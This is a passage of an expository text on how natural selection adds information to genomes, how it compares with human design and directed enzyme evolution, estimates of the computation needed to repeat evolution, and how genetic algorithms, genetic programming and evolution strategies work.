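
### Why weak selection is efficient

The gap between *C* and *NC* comes from drift, which Kimura and Worden left out by treating the spread of an allele as predictable. In a population of 100, an allele with no effect still has a 1% chance of becoming fixed from one copy. Selection can make fixation certain by letting only the carrier breed. This adds log₂100, or 6.6 bits, and uses 6.6 bits of *C*, so the gain exactly equals the old limit. When selection is weak, drift causes most of the change in the allele's frequency, and selection only slightly changes its chance of becoming fixed. The gain and the *C* used are both tiny, but the population can gain up to 100 bits per unit of *C*. Strong selection uses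 much of its *C* to make the allele spread quickly, which adds no information to the final genome.

Many weakly selected sites can together hold a lot of information, even when each holds too little to matter by itself. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining sites. The better allele at each site multiplied fitness by 1.01. Each site held only 0.088 bits, equivalent to having the better allele about two-thirds of the time instead of half. Together the sites held 88 bits, and the number of better alleles was about ten standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Maintaining this information required a *C* of only 0.0012 bits per generation.

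Selection has to maintain the information in a genome because mutations keep eroding it. If a separate death has to remove each harmful mutation, as Yudkowsky assumed, a population can hold information only up to roughly the inverse of the mutation rate per site. But in a sexual population some individuals inherit many harmful mutations and others few, so one death can remove several. The square-root argument in the discussion summary puts the limit closer to the inverse *square* of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues obtain the same scaling for weak selection when the population is large and mutation is frequent.

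The advantage shrinks as selection gets stronger. In simulations with 10,000 sites, once *C* reached about 0.1, changes in an allele's frequency depended increasingly on the other alleles it happened to be inherited with. Populations under extremely strong selection held less information than those under moderate selection, because selection removed useful variation at other sites. At any given *C*, populations without recombination held less information than those with it.

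### What depends on how genes combine

The bound of Hledík and colleagues holds however genes combine to determine fitness, and so does the one-bit limit for asexual populations that at most double each generation. In all the models, selection adds no information when there is no heritable variation in fitness. An animal can have only a limited number of offspring, which limits the variation in fitness that selection can act on.

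How closely a sexual population approaches its upper bound depends on how the effects of its genes combine. If most sites have effects that add or multiply independently, MacKay's rates are possible while useful variants last. But if an adaptation needs a particular combination of alleles, recombination can break it up, and the gain may fall below even Worden's limit. Worden's objection therefore shows that fast accumulation isn't guaranteed, but not that his limit holds for all species.

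Interactions also make it hard to measure how much information selection has added to a genome. Counting two bits for every site where any change would reduce fitness can greatly overestimate the amount. On Peck and Waxman's most rugged landscape, a bacterium's evolution stops after about 17 mutations. At that point a change at any of the 5,000,000 sites is harmful, so the method gives 10 million bits, even though selection has changed only about one site in 300,000 and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start.

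With an effective population of 10,000 and a *C* of 0.03, the general bound would allow selection to add up to 600 bits per generation in humans, enough to specify 10% of the genome in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

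## Natural selection compared with human design

Selection adds information to a genome only through differences in how many offspring survive. Human designers have other sources of information, and Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* is largely about this contrast. He points out that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He says he can't fully explain how human brains do this, but he lists some of the abilities involved. People can design a part to work with one they plan to add later, and they can change several connected parts together. They can learn from a single test, work out where a problem lies, and copy a solution from someone else.

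### What designers can do and selection cannot

Builders often lay empty pipes under a new street so that somebody can pull cables through them years later. The pipes cost money and are useless until then. An organ with only a future use would take energy to grow and bring no extra offspring, so selection would tend to remove it, however valuable it might have become. Organs that look like preparations for a later use had an earlier one. Feathers, for example, covered dinosaurs that could not fly, and probably kept them warm or attracted mates.

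Unlike human designers, natural selection can't make a change that works only if many parts change together. Sweden made such a change on 3 September 1967, when the whole country switched at once from driving on the left to driving on the right, because anyone who switched a day early would have risked a crash. The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a result of this limit on selection. It connects the brain to the voice box, but on the left side it runs down into the chest, loops around the main artery from the heart and comes back up the neck, a detour of several metres in a giraffe. An engineer would disconnect the nerve and run it the short way. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct route past the heart to the gills. When necks evolved and the heart moved away from the head, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each small lengthening did little harm, whereas moving the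 nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a different layout of both in the embryo.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted itself apart in a moderate wind in November 1940. Engineers studied the collapse, tested models in wind tunnels and designed later suspension bridges differently. When an animal dies young, by contrast, its genes become slightly rarer, and nothing in the population records why it died. Shulman and Bostrom note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

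Designers can also reason about causes. In 1765 James Watt worked out why the steam engines of his day burned so much coal. Each stroke filled the cylinder with steam and then cooled it to condense the steam, which meant that much of the heat went into rewarming the metal. Watt added a separate vessel for condensing, and his engines used less than half as much coal. Most random changes to the old engine would have affected parts that had nothing to do with the waste.

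If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes and lions don't benefit, whereas a programmer can put a piece of code on the internet for everyone. People can also copy genes between species. In 1978 scientists gave *E. coli* a gene for human insulin, and the bacteria produced insulin. Bacteria are a partial exception to Yudkowsky's point because they pass genes between species, including genes for antibiotic resistance, though animals rarely do.

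Yudkowsky concludes that natural selection is a bad model for anyone designing something. A planner who made random changes and waited 768 rounds for a 3% improvement would lose to any competent rival. In a reply beneath the essay, a reader fairly objects that the method might still be worth using if each round of testing uses few enough resources.

### Orgel's rule

Biologists often quote the chemist Leslie Orgel's rule that "evolution is cleverer than you are." They use it to warn people against calling a feature of an organism pointless, or a problem impossible for selection to solve, because they can't think of an answer themselves. Selection tests variants on real organisms under real conditions, so it can favour an arrangement whose advantages nobody has understood. The laryngeal nerve's route does have some use, since the nerve sends branches to the windpipe and gullet on its way up.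 But that hardly justifies a detour of several metres, because other nerves could reach both by shorter routes.

Some biological machinery is far beyond what engineers can build. Lenski's bacteria can copy themselves from glucose and a few salts in about an hour. Certain microbes turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures and pressures, while the industrial process needs more than 400°C and well over a hundred atmospheres. Yudkowsky concedes that people can't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly, but argues that they have been accumulating knowledge systematically for only about four hundred years and have already produced rockets, transistors and nuclear power plants. By his count, evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only three times. Two are microscopic: a motor that makes a cell's chemical fuel, and the rotating tail of bacteria.

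Natural selection produces designs slowly, but it has acted on enormous populations for almost four billion years, so its products can be better than anything people have made.

Human technology also involves more trial and error than Yudkowsky's contrast suggests. The engineer John Smeaton improved the older steam engine a good deal by changing one dimension at a time and measuring the result. In the 1940s, penicillin producers exposed mould to X-rays and ultraviolet light and kept the strains with the highest yields. But people choose which variations to try, remember which failed, and can stop to think when progress slows.

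### Directed evolution of enzymes

The penicillin work resembles directed evolution, in which people supply the goal and the test but leave the changes largely to chance. Frances Arnold received half of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for applying it to enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Many enzymes work poorly in industrial solvents. Chen and Arnold (1993) point out in *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments* that reasoning is an inefficient way to choose improvements when nobody knows an enzyme's structure in detail or understands what limits its activity.

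Their enzyme was subtilisin E, a bacterial protein of 275 amino acids that cuts up other proteins. In a mixture containing 40% of the solvent dimethylformamide (DMF), it was about 240 times less efficient than in water. Chen and Arnold had already reported two helpful substitutions (replacements of one amino acid by another) in *Enzyme Engineering for Nonaqueous Solvents*. The 1993 work began with a variant that combined four substitutions.

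In each round, Chen and Arnold copied most of the gene in a test tube under conditions that caused frequent copying errors. They put the copies into bacteria, which grew into colonies, each producing its own variant of the enzyme. They then used a filter to transfer the enzyme to a plate containing DMF and casein, a milk protein. Wherever the enzyme was active, it digested the casein and left a clear halo. They took the gene from the colony with the largest halo and started the next round with it.

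After three rounds and about 4,000 colonies, the enzyme had six more substitutions, making ten in all. It was 256 times as efficient as the natural enzyme in 60% DMF and 131 times as efficient in 85% DMF. Most of this improvement came from the four substitutions in the starting variant. In 40% DMF, where Chen and Arnold measured every stage, the starting variant was about 47 times as efficient as the natural enzyme, and the three rounds multiplied that by about three.

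The search was still small. There are about 2 × 10^19 ways to add six substitutions to a protein of this length, far too many to test. As in the weasel program, keeping each improvement meant that the whole combination didn't have to be found at once.

Chen and Arnold did things that natural selection could not. They could test the enzyme in a solvent, DMF, that would have harmed the bacteria, because the filter separated the enzyme's activity from the bacteria's survival. They also made the test harder as the enzyme improved. The natural enzyme was too weak to screen at high concentrations of DMF, so the earlier work used plates with 27%. The variant with four substitutions allowed them to use 35%. Planning a series of harder tests is a kind of foresight, even though each mutation is random.

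The method also shares some weaknesses with natural selection. Chen and Arnold warn that the chosen path may lead to a dead end, because each round continues from a single winner. Three of the six new substitutions did not measurably increase activity when tested alone in 20% DMF. They had appeared in the same round as a useful one, so they may have come along with it, much as the red colour probably did in Lenski's bacteria. Chen and Arnold thought there might be another explanation, because all three made the enzyme slightly more stable.

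All ten substitutions lie in loops on the enzyme's surface, near the site where the reaction takes place, and seven of them also occur in related natural enzymes. Chen and Arnold therefore suggested concentrating future mutations in these loops, which would make the search less random.

The original procedure discards the information that each round's losing variants could provide. Protein engineers now often measure a few hundred variants, good and bad, and train a machine-learning model to predict an enzyme's activity from its sequence. Four positions with 20 possible amino acids each allow 160,000 combinations. The model can rank all of them, and the laboratory then tests only the most promising. These may include a combination in which each change would be harmful alone, which one-step-at-a-time selection would miss. Other models, trained on millions of natural protein sequences, can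 suggest plausible mutations before anyone has measured a variant. Predictions are less reliable for sequences far from the training data, so laboratory tests are still necessary.

### The cost of repeating evolution in a computer

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, and several philosophers and technologists see this as a reason to expect that engineers can produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. In one, intelligence can't be extremely hard to design if a blind process produced it. In the other, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution by running evolutionary algorithms. The second version depends on how much computation this would take.

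Testing candidates typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a brain probably means simulating it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons rather than animals. They assume there are 10^19 insects, each with 100,000 neurons like a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover other animals. That gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations to simulate one second of activity, and a realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million. Other models need more or fewer operations, by factors of up to several thousand.

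They estimate that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate a billion years of this in one year. The lower figure seems too low, since their own assumptions give about 10^34. Over a year, the published range comes to roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate for her forecast of when AI would transform the world. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes her calculation. She used nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that their nervous systems together perform about as much computation as those of much larger animals. About 10^21 worms each perform 10,000 operations per second, or 10^25 in total. Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds, which gives about 10^41 operations.

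The largest published estimates for training a single AI model are about 5 × 10^26 operations. Repeating evolution would therefore take about 200 trillion times as much computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, the computation available for training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate the gap would close in roughly 26 years, but that growth depends partly on companies spending more every year, which is unlikely to continue that long.

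Cotra's figure covers brains but not their surroundings, and Sempere objected that a simulated animal needs a simulated world to live in. Ahuja and Schmidt's draft review of such criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, lists one estimate of 10^60 operations for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Another estimate divides the solar energy that reached the Earth by the theoretical minimum energy per operation, which gives 10^45 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt replace that minimum with the efficiency of a human body and get 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. This agreement is weak support for Cotra's figure, because converting biological energy to computer operations is largely guesswork.

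An evolutionary search probably doesn't need to simulate nature in full physical detail. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning would produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature would.

### Evolution was not searching for intelligence

For the same reason, the estimates may be far too high. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it leads to more offspring, and a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. An animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. An engineer could select for intelligence in every generation, skip the evolution of metabolism because computers run on electricity, and move a population away from a local optimum.

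Shulman and Bostrom say that these savings could amount to 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they know of no good way to narrow the range. This uncertainty matters more than the exact number of worms, because a saving of about 14 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's estimate of 10^41 down to the computation used in the largest training runs so far, while a saving of five would leave it a billion times more than those runs used.

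### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

All these calculations assume that evolution on a planet like Earth would usually produce intelligence. If it did so on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone who wondered how often intelligence evolves would still be living on a planet where it had. But a simulation of one Earth would almost certainly not produce intelligence, and simulating enough Earths to produce it would take an unimaginable amount of computation.

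There are two main views on how much our existence shows about whether intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Every observer finds that intelligence evolved, so this fact alone doesn't show whether it was easy. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence also favours theories with many observers. In this example, that multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

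They therefore look for evidence that observers would not be certain to find. Octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools and learn complex behaviour. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so considerable intelligence has evolved more than once from a very simple nervous system. This suggests that the steps from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals did not require extraordinary luck. We can infer less from it about the origin of neurons, which these animals all inherited, or about the step to human intelligence, which has happened only once.

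Timing gives another clue. Suppose that evolution needed *n* improbable steps in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is then proportional to *t*^*n*. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among similar planets where all the steps succeeded in time, the fraction that finished as early as the Earth did would be

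$$\left(\frac{4.5}{5.6}\right)^n$$

This is about a fifth with seven steps and about 1% with twenty. Hundreds of improbable steps are therefore very unlikely, but a few steps could have been almost arbitrarily improbable and we could not tell from the timing. Ahuja and Schmidt list an adjustment of up to six orders of magnitude for this kind of luck, which would raise Cotra's estimate to 10^47.

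## How a genetic algorithm works

People have run evolutionary searches on computers since the 1950s. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and improving it by trial and error. Changes to the machine would serve as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. According to *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015), Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first substantial experiments, working in Princeton between 1953 and 1956. He observed patterns in a computer that copied themselves, exchanged parts and lived as parasites on one another. Fraser (1957), in *Simulation of Genetic Systems by Automatic Digital Computers I. Introduction*, simulated reproduction and selection to answer questions in genetics. Three groups then developed practical methods independently in the 1960s. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Berlin invented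 evolution strategies, at first to find shapes with little drag. Lawrence Fogel in San Diego developed evolutionary programming, which he used to evolve simple abstract machines that predicted the next symbol in a sequence. John Holland in Michigan developed genetic algorithms, which he set out in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. He got the idea from Fisher's 1930 book on natural selection, according to MIT Technology Review's *Unnatural Selection* (2005). In the early 1990s John Koza promoted genetic programming, in which the candidates are themselves programs. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, treat all four methods as variants of one technique.

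### Setting up the search

A typical genetic algorithm runs as follows:

```
create N random genotypes
score each one with the fitness function
repeat
    repeat until there are N offspring
        select two parents, favouring higher scores
        with probability p_c, cross them over; otherwise copy them
        change each symbol of the two offspring with probability p_m
    score the offspring
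    replace the old population with the offspring
until the stopping rule applies
return the best genotype found
```

Before running a genetic algorithm, a person must choose an encoding, which determines how a genotype describes a candidate solution. Holland mostly used strings of bits. For a factory schedule, the genotype may be a list of starting times, and for a tour of several cities, it may be the order of the visits.

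The encoding also determines which solutions are neighbours. In ordinary binary notation, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so getting from 7 to 8 means changing all four bits at once. Suppose fitness peaks at 8 and falls steadily on either side. Changing any single bit of 0111 gives 15, 3, 5 or 6, all worse than 7, so a search that changes one bit at a time gets stuck at 7. The encoding creates this local optimum, which the problem itself does not have. A Gray code removes it because consecutive numbers always differ by one bit. For example, 7 becomes 0100 and 8 becomes 1100.

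The first population is usually random and spread as evenly over the possible genotypes as the programmer can manage. Some people add known good solutions, though Eiben and Schoenauer warn that adding misleading solutions is worse than adding none.

The fitness function may be a formula, a simulation or a physical test. Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that in most real problems evaluating it takes 99% of the computation, which is why researchers measure a search by its number of evaluations. Its output is often the only information about the problem that the algorithm receives.

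### One generation by hand

For example, a genetic algorithm might start with four strings of eight bits and score each string's fitness as the number of ones in it. The best string, 11111111, is obvious without a search, but the steps would be the same if fitness had to be measured in a wind tunnel.

Proportional selection gives each string a chance of becoming a parent equal to its share of the population's total fitness. Programmers also call it roulette-wheel selection, because it works like a wheel on which fitter strings have wider slots.

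| String | Genotype | Fitness | Chance per spin | Expected selections in four spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11101101 | 6 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| B | 01011101 | 5 | 31.25% | 1.25 |
| C | 00110100 | 3 | 18.75% | 0.75 |
| D | 10000001 | 2 | 12.5% | 0.5 |

The mean fitness is 4, and the parents should average 4.625. The Price equation gives the same gain of 0.625. It sets the gain equal to the covariance between fitness and relative fitness, which is the variance in fitness (2.5) divided by the mean (4).

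Suppose four spins of the wheel give A, B, C and A again. D leaves no offspring, and the parents average 5, slightly better than expected. One-point crossover then cuts both parents in each pair at the same random place and swaps everything after the cut. In this example, the cut falls after the third bit for A and B, and after the fifth for C and A.

| Parents, with a space at the cut | Offspring | Fitness |
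|---|---|---|
| 111 01101 and 010 11101 | 11111101 | 7 |
| | 01001101 | 4 |
| 00110 100 and 11101 101 | 00110101 | 4 |
| | 11101100 | 5 |

The mean is still 5, because crossover has only moved ones from one string to another. But one offspring has seven ones, more than any string in the first population.

All four original strings have a zero in the seventh position, so crossover cannot produce 11111111 without a mutation there. With a mutation rate of 1 in 32 per bit, on average one of the 32 bits in the offspring changes. Suppose it is the seventh bit of 01001101, which becomes 01001111. The mean rises to 5.25, compared with 4 at the start. If this string mates with 11111101 in the next generation, and the cut falls after the fourth, fifth or sixth bit, one of their offspring will have eight ones.

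The mutation was also lucky. Twelve of the 32 bits were zeros, so flipping a random bit had a 37.5% chance of helping, and this chance falls as the strings improve.

### Choices within the loop

Proportional selection is sensitive to how the scores are scaled. If every string in the example scored 1,000 points more, the ranking would be the same, but each string's chance would be almost exactly 25% and selection would have almost no effect. If A instead scored 60 while the others kept their original scores, it would have an 86% chance at every spin, and its descendants would soon replace the other strings.

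Tournament selection avoids both problems by using only the ranking. The program draws a few candidates at random and takes the fittest as a parent. In tournaments of two, the chances of A, B, C and D are about 44%, 31%, 19% and 6%, however much their scores differ. Larger tournaments favour the best candidates more strongly. Eiben and Schoenauer describe tournament selection as the most widely used method.

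Even tournaments of two impose strong selection by biological standards. The best genotype's share of the population roughly doubles each generation while it is rare, so in a population of 1,000 it can take over in about 13 generations if mutation and crossover leave its copies intact. By the formula given earlier, a natural mutation with a 3% advantage would take about 460 generations.

Researchers have long disagreed about crossover. Holland and his followers thought it essential. Their building-block hypothesis is that fit strings owe their fitness to short combinations of symbols, and that crossover brings together good combinations from different parents. Clegg (2008), in *An Introduction to Evolution for Computer Scientists*, reports objections that the hypothesis lacks a theoretical basis, but notes that nobody has developed a good alternative explanation of why genetic algorithms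 work. The inventors of evolution strategies and evolutionary programming originally used no crossover at all. Eiben and Schoenauer give the sensible answer that crossover is worth using if two solutions to the problem can be combined in a meaningful way.

Simple crossover sometimes produces invalid solutions. For example, if a tour must visit each of five cities once, crossing ABCDE with EDCBA after the second city gives ABCBA, which repeats A and B and omits D and E. Programmers therefore write special crossover operators for tours. One such operator copies a stretch of one parent and fills in the remaining cities in the order they appear in the other.

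Most mutations should be small, so that offspring resemble their parents. If too many are large, the search becomes a random walk. But occasional large mutations are useful because they restore lost diversity and mean the search can in principle reach any genotype.

In the worked example, the offspring replaced all their parents, so the best string could be lost. Many programs therefore copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism. Others replace only one candidate at a time.

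Most people stop the search after a fixed number of evaluations or when the best score has not improved for a while. Chance affects every step, so a single run is weak evidence of how good an algorithm is. Eiben and Schoenauer describe comparisons based on more than 15 runs from different starting populations. They add that an engineer who wants one good design can keep the best result and ignore bad runs, whereas a company that makes a new timetable every day needs a method that rarely fails.

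### Programs as trees

In genetic programming the genotype is a program, which can grow or shrink during the search. Koza represented programs as trees. The formula *x*² + 3, for example, has a plus sign at the top and two branches, one for *x*² and one for 3. Crossover swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of the other, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. The computer scores a program by running it, usually on several inputs.

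Suppose we want a formula that gives −1, 1, 5 and 11 when *x* is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The formula *x*² + 3 is off by a total of 10, and (*x* − 1)(*x* + 2) is off by 4. Swapping the 3 in the first formula with the branch *x* − 1 in the second produces *x*² + *x* − 1, which gives all four values correctly, and 3(*x* + 2), which is off by 26. Real searches usually need many thousands of evaluations, because far more swaps produce a wrong formula, such as 3(*x* + 2), than a correct one.

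Swapping whole branches always produces a complete formula, whereas swapping random pieces of program text would usually produce an invalid program. The programmer must still make sure every operation accepts every possible input, for example by deciding what division by zero should return.

Evolved programs also tend to fill up with code that does nothing, such as adding a number and then subtracting it again. Clegg describes this "bloat" as a big problem in the history of genetic programming. It makes programs slower to run and harder to read. One proposed explanation is that useless code protects the useful parts, since a swap that hits the useless code does no damage. Limiting the size of the trees or penalising large ones controls bloat.

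Koza's group used the method to generate electronic circuits. MIT Technology Review reports that the group's program first arrived at designs that engineers had patented in the 1930s and 1940s, and that later versions produced two new controller circuits, which Koza and two colleagues patented.

### Numbers and step sizes

The Berlin group began with a physical object. In June 1964 they put a jointed plate in a wind tunnel and looked for the shape with the least drag, which they expected to be flat. Adjusting one joint at a time got stuck at an S-shaped fold, and so did a method that followed the local slope. Rechenberg suggested changing all the joints at once, at random and mostly by small amounts, and keeping the new shape unless it was worse. This simple method did better than the other two, as Beyer and Schwefel (2002) recount in *Evolution strategies*.

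When the group moved to computers, the genotype became a list of real numbers, and each mutation added a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to every number. The standard deviation of this curve is called the step size. Almost half of mutations are improvements when the step size is tiny, but each improvement is very small, while almost all mutations fail when the step size is huge. Rechenberg analysed two simple fitness landscapes and found that progress was fastest when about one mutation in five succeeded, however many variables there were.

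This gave the one-fifth rule, which increases the step size when more than a fifth of mutations succeed and decreases it when fewer do. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) describes a version that multiplies the step size by a number *F* after each success and divides it by *F*^(1/4) after each failure. With *F* = 1.5, a success increases the step size by 50% and a failure reduces it by about 10%. One success and four failures cancel out, so the step size settles where about a fifth of mutations succeed. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) applies the same rule to the number of offspring in a genetic algorithm.

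An alternative is to put the step size into the genotype, where it mutates along with the solution. A candidate with a suitable step size tends to have fitter offspring, which inherit that step size. Schwefel tried this with two ways of replacing parents. With five parents and 35 offspring, a (5 + 35) strategy keeps the best five of all 40, while a (5, 35) strategy keeps the best five offspring and discards the parents, even if they were better.

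Deliberately discarding good solutions can help the search, though critics thought it absurd. A parent may combine a good solution with a step size that no longer suits its surroundings, and keeping that parent could block progress for a long time. Beyer and Schwefel recommend at least five offspring per parent, in line with the success rate of one in five. With fewer offspring, selection favours steps that are too small, because small steps succeed more often.

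A single step size still works badly on a long, narrow ridge, because steps short enough to stay on the ridge are far too short to make progress along it. By 1975, Schwefel had investigated mutations that changed several variables in a coordinated way, but Beyer and Schwefel say that a lack of computing power and theory held the idea back. Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier made the idea practical in the 1990s with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES).

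In each generation, CMA-ES draws λ candidates

$$x_i = m + \sigma y_i, \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

Here *m* is the centre of the search, *σ* the overall step size, and *C* a covariance matrix that describes the shape of the cloud of candidates. At first the cloud is usually round. The algorithm ranks the candidates and moves *m* to a weighted average of the best μ of them, typically the top half. It then updates the matrix:

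$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\,C + c_1\,p p^{\top} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_i y_i^{\top}$$

The sum covers the steps *y_i* that led to the best candidates, with weights *w_i* that add up to 1. The vector *p* is a running record of how *m* has moved in recent generations, and *c*₁ and *c*_μ are small learning rates. Each update slightly reduces the influence of the old shape and stretches the cloud in the directions that recently produced good candidates. If the best steps increased two variables together, the next candidates tend to change both in the same direction.

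The overall step size, *σ*, depends on the path of *m*. It grows when successive moves point the same way, because fewer and longer steps would have covered the same distance, and shrinks when the moves cancel out.

CMA-ES keeps no candidates from one generation to the next. It carries over only the centre, the step size, the matrix and the record of recent moves, so it resembles statistical estimation as much as breeding. Like tournament selection, it uses only the ranking of the candidates. The matrix contains 55 separate numbers for ten variables but about half a million for 1,000, which makes the full method impractical for very large problems.

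### Keeping the population varied

A population is useful only while its members differ. Once they are nearly identical, crossover produces almost nothing new, but evaluating each member takes as much computation as before. Researchers call this loss of variety premature convergence when it happens far from a good solution.

One remedy, fitness sharing, divides a candidate's fitness by the number of candidates close to it. Suppose a landscape has one peak of height 10 and another of height 6. When ten candidates are on the higher peak and six are on the lower one, every candidate has a shared fitness of 1, and selection no longer favours either peak. Without sharing, all 16 candidates would soon be on the higher peak.

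Island models instead divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. For example, ten islands of 100 candidates each might form a ring, with each island sending copies of its best two candidates to the next every 20 generations. A successful genotype then needs at least 160 generations to reach all ten islands, which gives the others time to develop alternatives. The arrangement resembles Wright's partly isolated groups, and it is convenient because each island can run on its own computer. The islands behave as one population if migration is too frequent, but without any migration they are ten small searches that cannot combine their results.

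Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, ignores progress towards the goal. It scores a candidate by how different its behaviour is from behaviours already seen:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big(b(x),\, b_i\big)$$

Here *b*(*x*) describes the behaviour of candidate *x*, *b*₁ to *b_k* are the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones, and *d* measures the distance between two behaviours. Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in a maze, using a robot's final position as its behaviour. When they rewarded robots for ending close to the exit, the search tended to get stuck in a dead end near it. Novelty search soon ran out of new places to reach in the dead end, so it favoured robots that went elsewhere, and some of these found the exit.

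Selecting for novelty alone works in a maze because the number of places to go is limited. It works poorly when there are endless ways to be different and useless. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, combines variety with quality. The user chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The program repeatedly picks a candidate from a random occupied cell, mutates it, evaluates the result and finds its cell. It keeps the new candidate if the cell is empty or if the new candidate is fitter than the one already there. Candidates compete only within a cell, so a mediocre one survives if no better one behaves similarly.

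For a six-legged robot, the features might be the fraction of time that each leg spends on the ground, divided into five levels. The grid then has 5⁶, or 15,625, cells, and the search looks for the fastest gait for each. Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a robot such a collection. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried other gaits from the collection until it found one that still worked.

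### What people still have to design

Turing expected his method to be faster than natural selection, partly because the experimenter would not be limited to random mutations. He thought an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it. In a standard genetic algorithm, however, mutations are random, and people apply their understanding mainly before the search begins.

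People make many of the design decisions when they choose the encoding. If the genotype of an aircraft is a list of dimensions, somebody has already decided that it will have wings, a tail and a fuselage, and the search can only adjust their proportions. Clegg observed in 2008 that nobody had evolved a whole car or house, and that people usually let the algorithm vary a few features of an existing design. This makes the search manageable but limits it to designs similar to the original. Genetic programming allows more freedom, though a person still has to choose the operations from which the search builds its programs. In novelty search and MAP-Elites, someone has to decide which differences in behaviour matter.

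Choosing the settings also takes work. Eiben and Schoenauer note that the effect of even one parameter, such as the population size, is often unpredictable, and that most researchers try dozens of runs for each combination of settings. According to MIT Technology Review, David Goldberg, a former student of Holland's, concluded after years of such work that the algorithms were often more complex than the problems.

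The fitness function is the hardest part to get right. A careless one can give high scores to candidates that don't do what the designer wanted, and even an accurate one may not guide the search. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, imagines trying to evolve a camera from assorted materials. If a working camera scores 1 and everything else scores 0, partial progress doesn't raise the score, as in a weasel program that credits only the complete sentence. The fitness function has to reward a lens, a dark box, a shutter and a way of moving the film, in a suitable order, without favouring objects that merely look like cameras. Writing such a function requires already knowing a great deal about how to build a camera.

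Toffoli accepts that a lens alone could evolve from a simple requirement, as in Nilsson and Pelger's model of the eye. But he argues that natural selection, unlike an engineer who has promised a camera, never had to deliver a particular product. Cheetahs are fast, but selection would have favoured stealth just as readily if stealth had brought more offspring.

This objection is strong when a design has many parts that are useless on their own. It matters much less when a good design is hard to find but easy to recognise. The Berlin students could measure the drag on their plate without knowing how to reduce it, and Chen and Arnold could pick out better enzymes without understanding them.

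## Which problems evolutionary search solves and where it stalls

Even with an accurate fitness function, an evolutionary search may not find a good solution in a reasonable time. Finding the best string of 100 bits can take about a thousand evaluations on one fitness landscape and more than 10^30 on another. John Holland looked for a general reason why genetic algorithms work, but later theorists have mostly calculated how long simple algorithms take on particular landscapes.

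### Holland's schema theorem

A schema is a template in which an asterisk stands for either symbol. For example, `****11**` matches every eight-bit string with ones in the fifth and sixth positions. Its order, *o*, is the number of fixed positions (two), and its defining length, *d*, is the distance between the first and last of them (one). For a genetic algorithm with proportional selection and one-point crossover, White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, gives Holland's theorem as

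$$E[m'] \ge m \cdot \frac{f}{\bar f} \cdot (1-p_m)^{o} \cdot \left(1-\frac{p_c\,d}{\ell-1}\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of strings that match the schema in one generation, *m*′ is the number in the next, and *E* is the expected value. The average fitness of the matching strings is *f*, that of the whole population is *f̄*, and *ℓ* is the length of a string. The probabilities of mutation and crossover are *p_m* and *p_c*. Selection multiplies the number of matching strings by their relative fitness. The last two factors allow for mutation changing one of the fixed positions and crossover cutting between them.

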